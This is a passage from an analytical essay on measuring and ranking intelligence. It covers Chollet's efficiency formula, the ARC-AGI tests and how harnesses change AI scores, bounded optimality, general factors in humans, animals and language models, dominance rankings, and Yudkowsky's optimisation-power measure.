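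| Left for the learner to supply | 600 bits | 400 bits |
| Score | 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.35 | 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.60 |

B needed a third as much practice as A, but A ranks higher because it started with much less prior knowledge. For a lookup table with the whole solution built in, the game has a generalisation difficulty of zero, so the table scores zero however well it plays.

The order of A and B depends on whether we count built-in knowledge against them. Chollet distinguishes "developer-aware" generalisation, which allows for what the developers put in, from "system-centric" generalisation, which ignores it. If we ignore it here, A's score becomes 0.9 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.1 and B's becomes 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 8.1, so B leads. We would include built-in knowledge to judge how much credit a system deserves for its skill, but we might well leave it out to predict which system will learn the next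 such task sooner, since B will still have that knowledge.

The formula ranks any two systems within a scope. It is less sensitive to the choice of universal machine than the Legg–Hutter measure, because a compiler adds a fixed number of bits to a length instead of multiplying a weight by a power of two. If the solution is a million bits long, a 1,000-bit compiler hardly changes the shares, but the compiler can still matter when priors and experience are both close to zero.

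The choice of scope matters more. Chollet says the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective, and he recommends using the tasks that people deal with. Humans navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four, so a scope made up of four-dimensional mazes would rank them low. He also rejects a single absolute scale for all intelligences. His definition can therefore support a principle about people and machines on human tasks, but not one about any two minds. The definition is independent of a contest outside the scope, but Chollet offers no theorem linking a higher score to winning such a contest.

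### The ARC tests

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, since it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is designed to hold priors and experience roughly equal, so that differences in skill reflect differences in efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on what Chollet takes to be innate human knowledge about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. They avoid language and learned symbols such as arrows. The final test puzzles are kept secret to stop developers from solving them in advance.

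The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the standard for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. A system's score on a level is the ratio of that person's number of actions to its own, squared, with a maximum of 100%. If the person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores 1%.

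Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, according to the results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The table also lists its scores on the first version (98.5%) and the second (95.8%). Smaller systems have improved too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best score on the second version in the foundation's annual competition was 24% in 2025, at a computing cost of $0.20 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that a fourth version is due early in 2027.

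These scores show considerable power on unfamiliar puzzles, but they are weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's sense. He wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and today's leading models learn from enormous amounts of text before they see a puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This shows efficient use of experience within a game, but the action count leaves out experience from training.

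Practice on similar puzzles is a further complication. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format had become public. Opus 5 gained much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than that predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with practice on similar games, but they don't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

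### Where the agent ends and its tools begin

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, each using a different harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the adapter, at $18,817. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

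The case for counting the adapter as part of the agent is that it mostly provides memory. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a notepad would also play badly, and we would not judge their intelligence by the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a similar case for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing mathematical problems but scored only 7.8% on these games. It scored 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and long conversations were condensed.

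Other harnesses contain part of the solution. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one in a test with Duke University. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the tester reports them and their cost. This fits his definition, because general-purpose memory adds no knowledge of the task, whereas a hand-made strategy builds in prior knowledge.

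Chollet's rule still leaves more than one permissible harness, and the choice can change the order of two models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

All the standard scores except GPT-6 Astra's come from Faisal, and the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is apparently an adapter score. Fable leads both OpenAI models on the standard harness and trails both with the adapter. The gaps in the right-hand column are small, partly because the scoring gives no credit for beating the human standard, but the gaps in the left-hand column are not. If we predicted that the more intelligent model would win, we would pick Fable based on the standard scores and GPT-6.2 based on the adapter scores.

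For a principle about conflict, it seems best to measure each party with the equipment it will have in the conflict. A score achieved with an adapter predicts little about how an agent will perform without it. If one side can take away the other's equipment, the principle's conditions have to include that possibility.

### The best program for a given machine

ARC-AGI-3 counts a system's actions but not how much it computes between them. Chollet's formula also leaves out computation. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases his definition as the speed of acquiring skill divided by experience, knowledge and priors, but the formula has no term for time, so a system that thinks for a year about each example can get the same score as one that thinks for a second. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions.

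*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, defines the best program for a particular machine in a particular environment. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that fits on the machine has a better expected result in that environment. The expected result depends partly on how fast the machine runs the program. One example is a mail sorter that must read the postcode on each letter before the letter reaches a switch. A larger neural network reads more accurately but takes longer, so the best program depends on the speed of the machine and of the mail.

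Finding the exact optimum is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. This allowance lets them prove results about programs built from simpler parts. Suppose the deadline is unknown. A program can run a method that takes one second, then one that takes two, then four, and so on. Whenever time runs out after the first second, the last method to finish had more than a quarter of the total time. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for the unknown deadline.

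Bounded optimality separates a program's quality from the power of its machine. Suppose the bounded optimal program, meaning the best possible one for a given machine, earns 10 points on a small machine and 100 on a large one. A program that earns 60 on the large machine is not bounded optimal, but it earns six times as much as the best program on the small machine. Ranking entities by how close they come to their machine's limit can therefore give a different order from ranking them by how much they achieve.

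Results within one environment are easy to rank, but a different environment can change the order. The looser standard is robust to details of the hardware, but it ignores differences in speed that could decide a contest. The link to outcomes is exact in one case, since a bounded optimal program has the best expected result of any program on its machine in its environment. But the measure is independent of the contest's outcome only if that environment is something other than the contest, and then the program may still lose the contest.

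Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited processing power, must respond in real time, and must be open to tasks that nobody planned for. AIXI is not intelligent by this definition because it assumes unlimited computation, and neither is the tic-tac-toe table, because it never adapts. The definition fails the first requirement because it doesn't rank intelligent systems against each other. Without a ranking, the requirements of robustness, independence and a link to outcomes can't be applied. Limits on time and resources still matter for the conditions of a principle, because a contest with a deadline may favour a different party from one without.

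### The anytime test

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to measure speed and learning together in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010). Their test is meant for any agent, fast or slow. The examiner can stop it at any time, but a longer test gives a better estimate. The agent goes through a series of computer-generated environments, the first lasting a tiny fraction of a second and each later one lasting longer. The environments become more complex after the agent earns positive rewards and simpler after negative ones.

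Hernández-Orallo and Dowe modify the Legg–Hutter environments. They measure an environment's complexity by its program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, which a computer can calculate. They also require that an agent's actions must always be able to affect its rewards. This excludes Leike and Hutter's heaven-and-hell environment, where only the first action affects rewards.

The time an agent spends thinking counts toward the time limit. The score in an environment is the average reward per action, so acting quickly doesn't raise the score by itself, but it lets an agent try more actions and learn more before time runs out. This advantage shrinks as the time in each environment increases, and a slow agent that learns well can catch up.

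Averaging lets an agent exploit a lucky run of rewards by doing nothing afterwards. To prevent this, the scoring discards more of the latest rewards the longer the agent waits. If the agent takes 100 actions in the first half of the period and then stops, only the first 50 count.

The anytime test gives every agent a score, and the examiner can obtain it without staging the contest. However, the ranking can depend on which universal machine is chosen to generate the environments, and it can change during the test if one agent is quick and another learns better. The test's treatment of speed may also not suit every contest, since in some the player who acts first wins, however poor its average action. There is also no theorem that the higher scorer will win. In the experiment that Legg and Veness mention, which used a simplified version of this test, people did no better than simple Q-learning.

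### When efficiency and power disagree

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. The doubt seems justified if intelligence is meant to predict who wins. Suppose a third learner, C, has reached a skill of only 0.3 on the task that A and B learned. Priors and experience together supplied a tenth of what it needed for that level, and it worked out the rest itself. Chollet's formula gives it 0.3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 2.7, well above A's 1.35 and B's 0.60. Yet C would probably lose to both if they competed at this task now.

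Running cheaply is different from learning efficiently, but it too can conflict with power. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program without neural networks that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per attempt. The 2025 competition winner solved 24% of a private set at $0.20 per attempt. For the price of one attempt by the winner, AlexNot could attempt about 5,700 puzzles and, if its success rate held, solve about 760 of them. Someone with thousands of ordinary puzzles and little money should prefer AlexNot, but its low price doesn't help with a puzzle that its methods can't solve.

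A principle about conflict therefore seems to need a measure of power that includes the tools and computing time each side will have. A principle about future growth, such as the argument for an intelligence explosion, seems to need a measure of efficiency. It also needs an estimate of how much practice and computation the learner will get, because even an efficient learner can't improve without something to learn from.

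A long conflict involves both current ability and the speed of learning. Suppose B starts at 900 points on some open-ended scale of ability and gains 10 a month, while C starts at 300 and gains 40. They draw level after 20 months. C is the more efficient learner, but it would lose a contest in the first year, and it would win one in the third only if B let it keep practising. B may be able to use its early lead to prevent that.

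## Checking whether many abilities reduce to one number

Most of the measures described so far weight results on many tasks to get one score, and changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two entities. The weights would hardly matter if an entity that did better at one task nearly always did better at the others. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in people for more than a century, and researchers have since looked for it in animals and AI models.

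### Extracting a general factor

The check starts with a table of correlations between scores on different tests. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 means they show no such tendency, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that children's results in very different school subjects all correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French to 0.40 for music and telling musical pitches apart. He concluded that one general ability, which he called *g*, contributes to every kind of mental work.

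Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. We rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 1, for a total variance of 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, provided that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The tests are interchangeable, so each has a weight of 1/2. The variance of the sum is therefore a quarter of the total of all sixteen entries in the correlation table. Four entries are 1, because each test correlates perfectly with itself, and the other twelve are 0.5, so the variance is (4 + 6) ÷ 4 = 2.5. The first component accounts for 2.5 of the total variance of 4, or 62.5%.

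For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*. Four uncorrelated tests still give 25%, so the percentage means little unless we know how many tests there were. The component also includes some variance that belongs to single tests, whereas factor analysis tries to isolate what the tests share. In the example, one hidden quantity, called the general factor, reproduces every correlation between the tests if it correlates at about 0.71 with each of them, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. It accounts for 50% of the variance, compared with 62.5% for the component.

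*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variance in people's test performance. The evidence that *g* exists as a statistical pattern is very strong. The psychologist John Carroll found this pattern in 1993 when he reanalysed more than 460 data sets.

### What could produce the correlations

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern does not require a general ability. A mind could consist of 1,000 small independent elements, each stronger in some people than in others. If each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the combined strength of those 500, then two tests share about 250 elements, half of what each uses, and their scores correlate at 0.5. Four such tests give the same table as before, and the first component again accounts for 62.5%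 of the variance, although no element accounts for more than 0.2% of the variance in any test.

Another explanation is that abilities help each other grow. Burkart and colleagues describe one such model, mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006. In this model, mental processes start out independent in infancy, but a child with a larger vocabulary learns more from explanations, and a child who reasons better guesses the meanings of more new words. By adulthood the abilities correlate, even though they had no common source.

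Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is closer to Thomson's theory. Each test requires some processes specific to its content, such as words or shapes, and some executive processes, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind. Most tests need the executive processes, so a weakness there limits performance on nearly all of them. Burkart and colleagues put the average correlation between working memory and *g* at 0.72, which fits this theory but would also fit a single general ability that working memory reflects.

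All these accounts can explain the same correlations in people, so *g* can help predict human performance whichever of them is right. But they lead to different expectations about other minds. If one property of brains underlies every ability, finding more of that property in another kind of entity would be a reason to expect it to do better at everything. If Thomson is right, an entity made of different elements could have almost any profile of abilities. Under mutualism, the profile depends on how the entity developed, and a machine whose makers built its parts separately might have little or no general factor.

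### What the human factor predicts

Burkart and colleagues write that *g* predicts outcomes such as school achievement, job performance, social mobility, health and survival better than specific abilities do on their own. Akbay's complaint that psychologists checked their tests mainly against school grades applies less to health and survival.

We can convert a correlation into the *p* of a general principle. If test scores and a later outcome both follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, then the probability that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people also has the better outcome is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. This is about 67% for *r* = 0.5 and about 60% for *r* = 0.3. For a single pair, 60% is not much better than a coin toss, but an employer who hires thousands of people would still notice the difference. The probability is higher for pairs whose scores are far apart.

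This is the closest thing to a working principle about unequal minds. People can be ranked, different batteries of tests rank them similarly, and their scores are regularly related to later outcomes. But those outcomes are how well each person does in life, and none is a contest between the two people compared, who mostly never meet.

### One population at a time

A general factor describes how the members of one population differ from each other. If arithmetic and reading correlate at 0.5 among adults, someone four standard deviations above the average in arithmetic will probably be about two above it in reading. A pocket calculator is much further above the average in arithmetic and can't read at all. The correlation describes adults, so it gives no reason to expect a calculator that is good at arithmetic to be good at reading too.

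*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the *g* factor is a feature of the sample of people and does not measure how general any one of them is. The same limit applies to item response theory, a family of methods that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Those estimates are relative to the population that supplied the answers, so they are not properly comparable with estimates from another population, even if both took the same test.

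Correlations between abilities can also be structured differently in different groups. Burkart and colleagues report that when researchers gave the same 15 tasks to chimpanzees and two-year-old children, two factors described the chimpanzees' scores and three described the children's, with no clear general factor in either group. A weighted sum that summarises one group's abilities well may therefore combine unrelated abilities in another.

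### General factors within animal species

As in human studies, researchers give several tasks to many animals of one species and look for a general factor. Mice have been studied most. The standard battery has five learning tasks, in which a mouse must associate a signal with a shock, avoid a shock, find its way through a maze, tell odours apart and locate a platform in a pool of water. In most of the studies that Burkart and colleagues review, a first factor accounts for 30% to 40% of the variance, including 38% in a study of 241 mice. Researchers also checked whether fear or sensory and motor abilities could explain the factor, and in one study of 43 mice it did not correlate with direct measures of any of these. In another study, of 26 mice, the factor predicted how well they inferred the meaning of a new item by exclusion. One study of 60 mice found no general factor.

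Results from other species are similar but rest on few animals.

| Species | Animals | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | First component 48% |
| Chimpanzees | 99 | 13 | General factor, about half of its variation heritable |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | First component 34% |
| Bowerbirds, first study | 21 | 6 | First component 27.5% |
| Bowerbirds, second study | 11 | 6 | First component 44% |

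The chimpanzees' scores were stable when researchers retested 86 of them two years later. Flaim and Blaisdell built a test battery for pigeons from tasks that researchers also give to people and other primates (*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, 2024).

Weak correlations are enough to produce these percentages, impressive as they look beside the human 40%. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive tasks and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. By the formula above, five tasks that all correlate at 0.185 give a first component of 35%, in the middle of the range for mice. Even five unrelated tasks would give 20%, and chance correlations push the figure higher in small samples. By the conversion used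 for people, an animal that beats another at one task would beat it at a second about 56% of the time. Poirier and colleagues call their results relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

*General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022) adds that different combinations of tasks can give different estimates of the factor. It also warns that a narrow mechanism can look like a general one. If every task in a battery rewards learning by association, individuals that learn associations quickly will do well on all of them.

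A few bird studies tested whether general scores were linked to outcomes. In the bowerbird study with 21 males, those with higher general scores mated more successfully, but the study with 11 males found no such connection. In the 2022 paper on wild birds, females with higher general performance tended to raise fewer young to leave the nest. These results give little support to the principle that more intelligent animals do better, though all three samples come from particular species in particular conditions.

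### Comparing one species with another

Comparisons between species, which treat each species as one test-taker, are more relevant to a general principle. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published experiments on 24 groups of primates in nine kinds of task, such as reaching food by an indirect route and tracking a hidden object. According to Burkart and colleagues, one factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings, and great apes ranked above all the others. Simon Reader and colleagues used reports of behaviour instead of experiments to compare 62 primate species on innovation, social learning, tool use, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance. If the five measures all correlated equally, that figure would imply a correlation of about 0.56 between each pair, three times the average that Poirier and colleagues found.

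Part of the difference probably comes from averaging, since a species average reduces the effect of one animal's bad day. Two studies that analysed individuals from several species together found no general factor. One used scores from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suggest that noise in individual scores hid the pattern, and that species close to each other in general ability may differ mainly in their specialities. That is plausible, but it also means the factor separates apes from lemurs much better than one ape from another.

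Their critics doubt that such a factor shows a general ability. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) also questions ranking species by cognitive ability. A principle that only predicts outcomes could survive the first criticism, because an abstraction can still be used to predict them. Among birds, for example, species with higher rates of innovation are more successful at colonising new places. The doubt about ranking is more damaging, because the principle needs a ranking to make predictions.

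In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues ran the broadest experiment, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learns to find food in one place, then watches someone move it to another, and fails if it searches the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the side of an opaque cylinder, then gets a transparent one, and fails if it reaches straight for the visible food. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of a species' success, and social group size was a poor predictor.

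Later work weakened this result. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalysed the A-not-B scores and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance, and that brain size was linked to self-control only among them. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, gave the cylinder task to great tits, which passed 80% of the time. That is almost level with crows and apes, though a great tit has 0.1% of a chimpanzee's brain volume. The birds given the A-not-B task did no better than chance. They were different species, so this isn't a direct reversal, but both tasks are supposed to measure the same kind of self-control. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015) had already objected that the two tasks give no insight into how self-control evolved.

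### Macphail's hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail drew a more radical conclusion from the difficulty of comparing species. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), he proposed as a null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intellect, either in kind or in degree. He thought humans differ from them because humans have a specific capacity for acquiring language. If he is right, a fox is no more intelligent than a rabbit, so no principle about greater and lesser intelligence can apply to them.

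His argument depends on what he called contextual variables. A fish may fail a test because it can't see the signal, can't easily make the required movement or doesn't want the reward. An experimenter has to rule these out before attributing the failure to the fish's intellect, and Macphail thought nobody had done so convincingly. The same difficulty arose with AI models, whose scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around them.

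Most of the published commentaries on Macphail's null hypothesis were hostile, but it has held up better than they suggested it would. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) reviews the evidence and finds that non-human vertebrates differ in degree but not in kind, mainly in how much an experimenter has to adjust the context before a species succeeds. Bastos and Taylor (2020) disagree in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, arguing from studies of birds that intelligence does vary between species and that association alone does not explain all intelligent behaviour.

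*Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, because nobody can ever be sure of having found the right context for testing a species. Defenders can always blame a species' failure on the test, but those who believe that species differ have a similar escape, since they can always take the failure at face value. A sensible check is whether a ranking survives several serious attempts to give the weaker species a fair test. Researchers have rarely made such attempts with distantly related species.

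### General factors in AI models

AI models are easier to test than animals, and their scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. The index uses a form of item response theory, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve with the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The steepness of the curve varies by benchmark. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and steepness together, much as chess organisations derive ratings from game results. It can therefore compare models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they did take. Like IQ, the scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixed it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and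 150 to GPT-5.

A single number leaves out differences in what models with the same index are good at. When Epoch looked for a second component in benchmark scores, it found one on which Anthropic's Claude models score high, and jokingly called it "Claudiness". Models that score high on it do better than their general capability predicts on tasks that require many steps of action, and worse on vision and mathematics. Two models with the same index could therefore have quite different chances of winning a contest that depends on reading images. The warning about comparing populations also applies to the index, because it comes from a population of AI models and offers no sound way to place a person or a crow on the same scale.

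Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid part of this problem with a method called ADeLe. They wrote descriptions of what a question demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge, with levels from 0 upwards. A language model then rates each question by these descriptions. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Because the levels depend on the descriptions, adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. The result is a profile of 18 numbers, which still have to be weighted to produce a ranking. The profiles predicted with about 88% accuracy whether two well-known systems would answer unfamiliar questions correctly.

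In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, and give each 10% of the total. Their list comes from the theory of human abilities that grew out of Carroll's work. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Equal weights avoid favouring one ability, but the score still depends on how the list is divided. Storing long-term memories and retrieving them count as two abilities, and GPT-5 scored zero on storage. If storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall to about 32%. An ability can't earn more than its 10%, so superhuman arithmetic does not make up for a poor memory.

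Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) tested 29 language models on 27 tasks and needed three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about a hundred models and found that one component explained roughly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. Within a family of similar models, scores on that component rose steadily with the amount of computation used in training. This suggests that the correlations are strong because training a larger model on more text improves nearly everything at once. If developers begin to train models for particular skills, the correlations could weaken.

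### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the "linear model", which places all intelligent beings on one scale from less to more intelligent. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence in terms of achieving goals in environments, but they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight all the possible goals and environments. Someone could divide abilities into types, weight the types and calculate an intelligence of 3.56, but another model would be about as plausible and give a very different result.

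Chilson and Schwitzgebel support this with examples from outside the usual range of tests. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would fail at nearly all their goals at the bottom of the sea. A dolphin that judged us by its own tasks would think us unintelligent. AI systems differ from every animal in architecture and history, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman performance in some areas and errors in others that few people would make. One absurd mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a system has broad abilities, because the correlations that make IQ tests informative come only from humans.

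In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2015) gives a reason to expect a mind's abilities to be uneven. His law is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others." Brains and computers are tiny compared with the world, so a useful program has to leave nearly everything out, and what it leaves out may be what is needed to solve another problem. A mind becomes more capable by combining many specialised programs and learning when to use each. Tooby thinks comparing parents with children encourages the illusion that a more intelligent being knows everything a less intelligent one knows, and more.

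Test scores in people, mice and AI models correlate positively. They would correlate negatively if every gain brought an equal loss, as the law seems to imply. Four abilities with a fixed total and equal variances, for example, would correlate at −1/3 on average. Tooby's own account explains the positive correlations. Combining programs enlarges the area in which a mind is competent and shrinks, but never eliminates, the area in which it isn't. One mind can therefore have many more useful programs than another. His argument supports the prediction that every mind will have blind spots, but not the conclusion that no mind is more capable overall.

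Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", so it loses less where correlations are strong. Carroll's data sets contradict the view, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite from Howard Gardner, that intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. Model X and Model Y will therefore often agree even if they share no tests. Suppose each model averages five abilities that the other leaves out, all scores follow a bell curve, and every pair of abilities correlates equally. The second column below gives the chance that the two models rank two random members of the population in the same order.

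| Correlation between abilities | Both models give the same order | One member dominates, 5 abilities | One member dominates, 20 abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 0.0002% |
| 0.185 | 68% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 58% | 37% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the models rank fewer than one pair in five differently, and most of those pairs are close. That is good enough for many purposes. At 0.185, the average correlation for animals, they rank nearly a third of pairs differently.

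The reply works within a population whose correlations somebody has measured. It does not help compare a person with a language model, or an octopus with a crow, because two entities of different kinds do not form a population with a known correlation. Researchers could test many kinds of entity together, as Reader and colleagues did with primates, but the answer would depend on which kinds and tasks they included. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem right that nobody has yet justified a single scale for comparing very different minds.

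### Dominance as a fallback

We can compare some entities without a scale, because one can dominate another on a list of abilities, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better, even though no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Every weighted average with positive weights then puts the dominant entity ahead, so Model X and Model Y must give the same ranking. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, scoring higher on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three. When storage counts for half the total, both scores drop, but GPT-5 still leads 32% to 15%.

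Dominance is rare when abilities are independent. With five abilities, each of two random entities has a 1 in 2 chance of being better at any one ability and a 1 in 32 chance of being better at all five. The chance that one dominates the other is therefore 1 in 16. With twenty abilities it is 1 in 524,288.

Correlation makes it much more likely that one entity is ahead on every ability, as the last two columns of the table show. When every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, the chance is exactly 2/(*k* + 1) for *k* abilities. The differences between the two entities then behave like X₁ − X₀, X₂ − X₀ and so on, where the X's are independent draws from the same bell curve. All the differences are positive only if X₀ is the smallest of the *k* + 1 draws, which has probability 1/(*k* + 1), and they are all negative equally often. The chance is one in three for five abilities and about one in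 ten for twenty.

Even a much stronger entity may fail to dominate. If A has a 95% chance of being better at each of twenty independent abilities, it is better at all twenty only 36% of the time. Humans do not dominate dogs if the list includes recognising people by smell, and a programmer who can't read a cancer slide does not dominate Ng's pigeons. Adding an ability to the list can break a tie or leave a ranked pair unranked, but it can't put B ahead of A if A was better on the shorter list. This makes dominance more robust than any weighted score, but it leaves many pairs unranked.

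A principle about one kind of contest can list only the abilities that matter in it. Someone predicting a chess match can ignore smell. The list has to be fixed before the contest, because adding and removing abilities until the winner dominates would bring back the circularity that independence rules out. It also has to include every ability that matters, since a list of chess abilities can't predict whether the owner of a chess program will turn the program off.

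## Measuring control in bits, and what physics adds

Several researchers have looked for a measure of intelligence that, like temperature, can compare things as different as soup and steel without anyone having to choose weights. Most of the candidates come from information theory, where a bit is the same amount of information whatever the subject, or from the physics of entropy.

### Optimisation power

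The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is the fraction of all possible outcomes that an agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, expressed in bits. Suppose a cleaning robot's goal is to park on its charger, which occupies one of the 1,024 squares of a floor. Reaching the charger puts the robot in the best 1/1,024 of outcomes, which is 10 bits. Stopping on the square it ranks 256th puts it in the best quarter, which is 2 bits.

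These numbers depend on how we divide the floor. If we divide it into 64 tiles of 16 squares each, the charger's tile is the best of 64, and parking there counts as 6 bits. The choice matters little within one task. If two robots have the same preferences and A ends up somewhere better than B, every outcome at least as good as A's is also at least as good as B's, so A never has fewer bits. But the choice can change the ranking between tasks. Suppose B's job is instead to adjust a boiler, and it finds the best of 128 settings, which is 7 bits. A leads by 10 to 7 if we count squares but trails by 6 to 7 if we count tiles. Both ways of dividing the floor are defensible, so the ranking is not robust, whereas a temperature reading doesn't depend on how we divide the thing we measure.

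*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a more general measure that uses a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If the robot was already rolling towards the charger and would have reached it half the time anyway, getting there counts as only one bit. Splitting an outcome into variants that the agent likes equally doesn't change the number of bits, because the variants' probabilities add up to the original. But someone has to choose the default. For a chess player it could be random legal moves or the moves of a typical beginner, and a win against a strong program counts as far more bits if the default is random moves.

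We also need to know what the agent wants. Any sequence of 30 coin flips would count as 30 bits of control if we assumed a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should assume a mind with a goal only if doing so shortens our description of events. Specifying the desired sequence takes 30 bits, so assuming a mind doesn't shorten the description. If the coin lands heads 30 times, "it wants heads" is a short description, but so is "it always lands heads", which doesn't require a mind.

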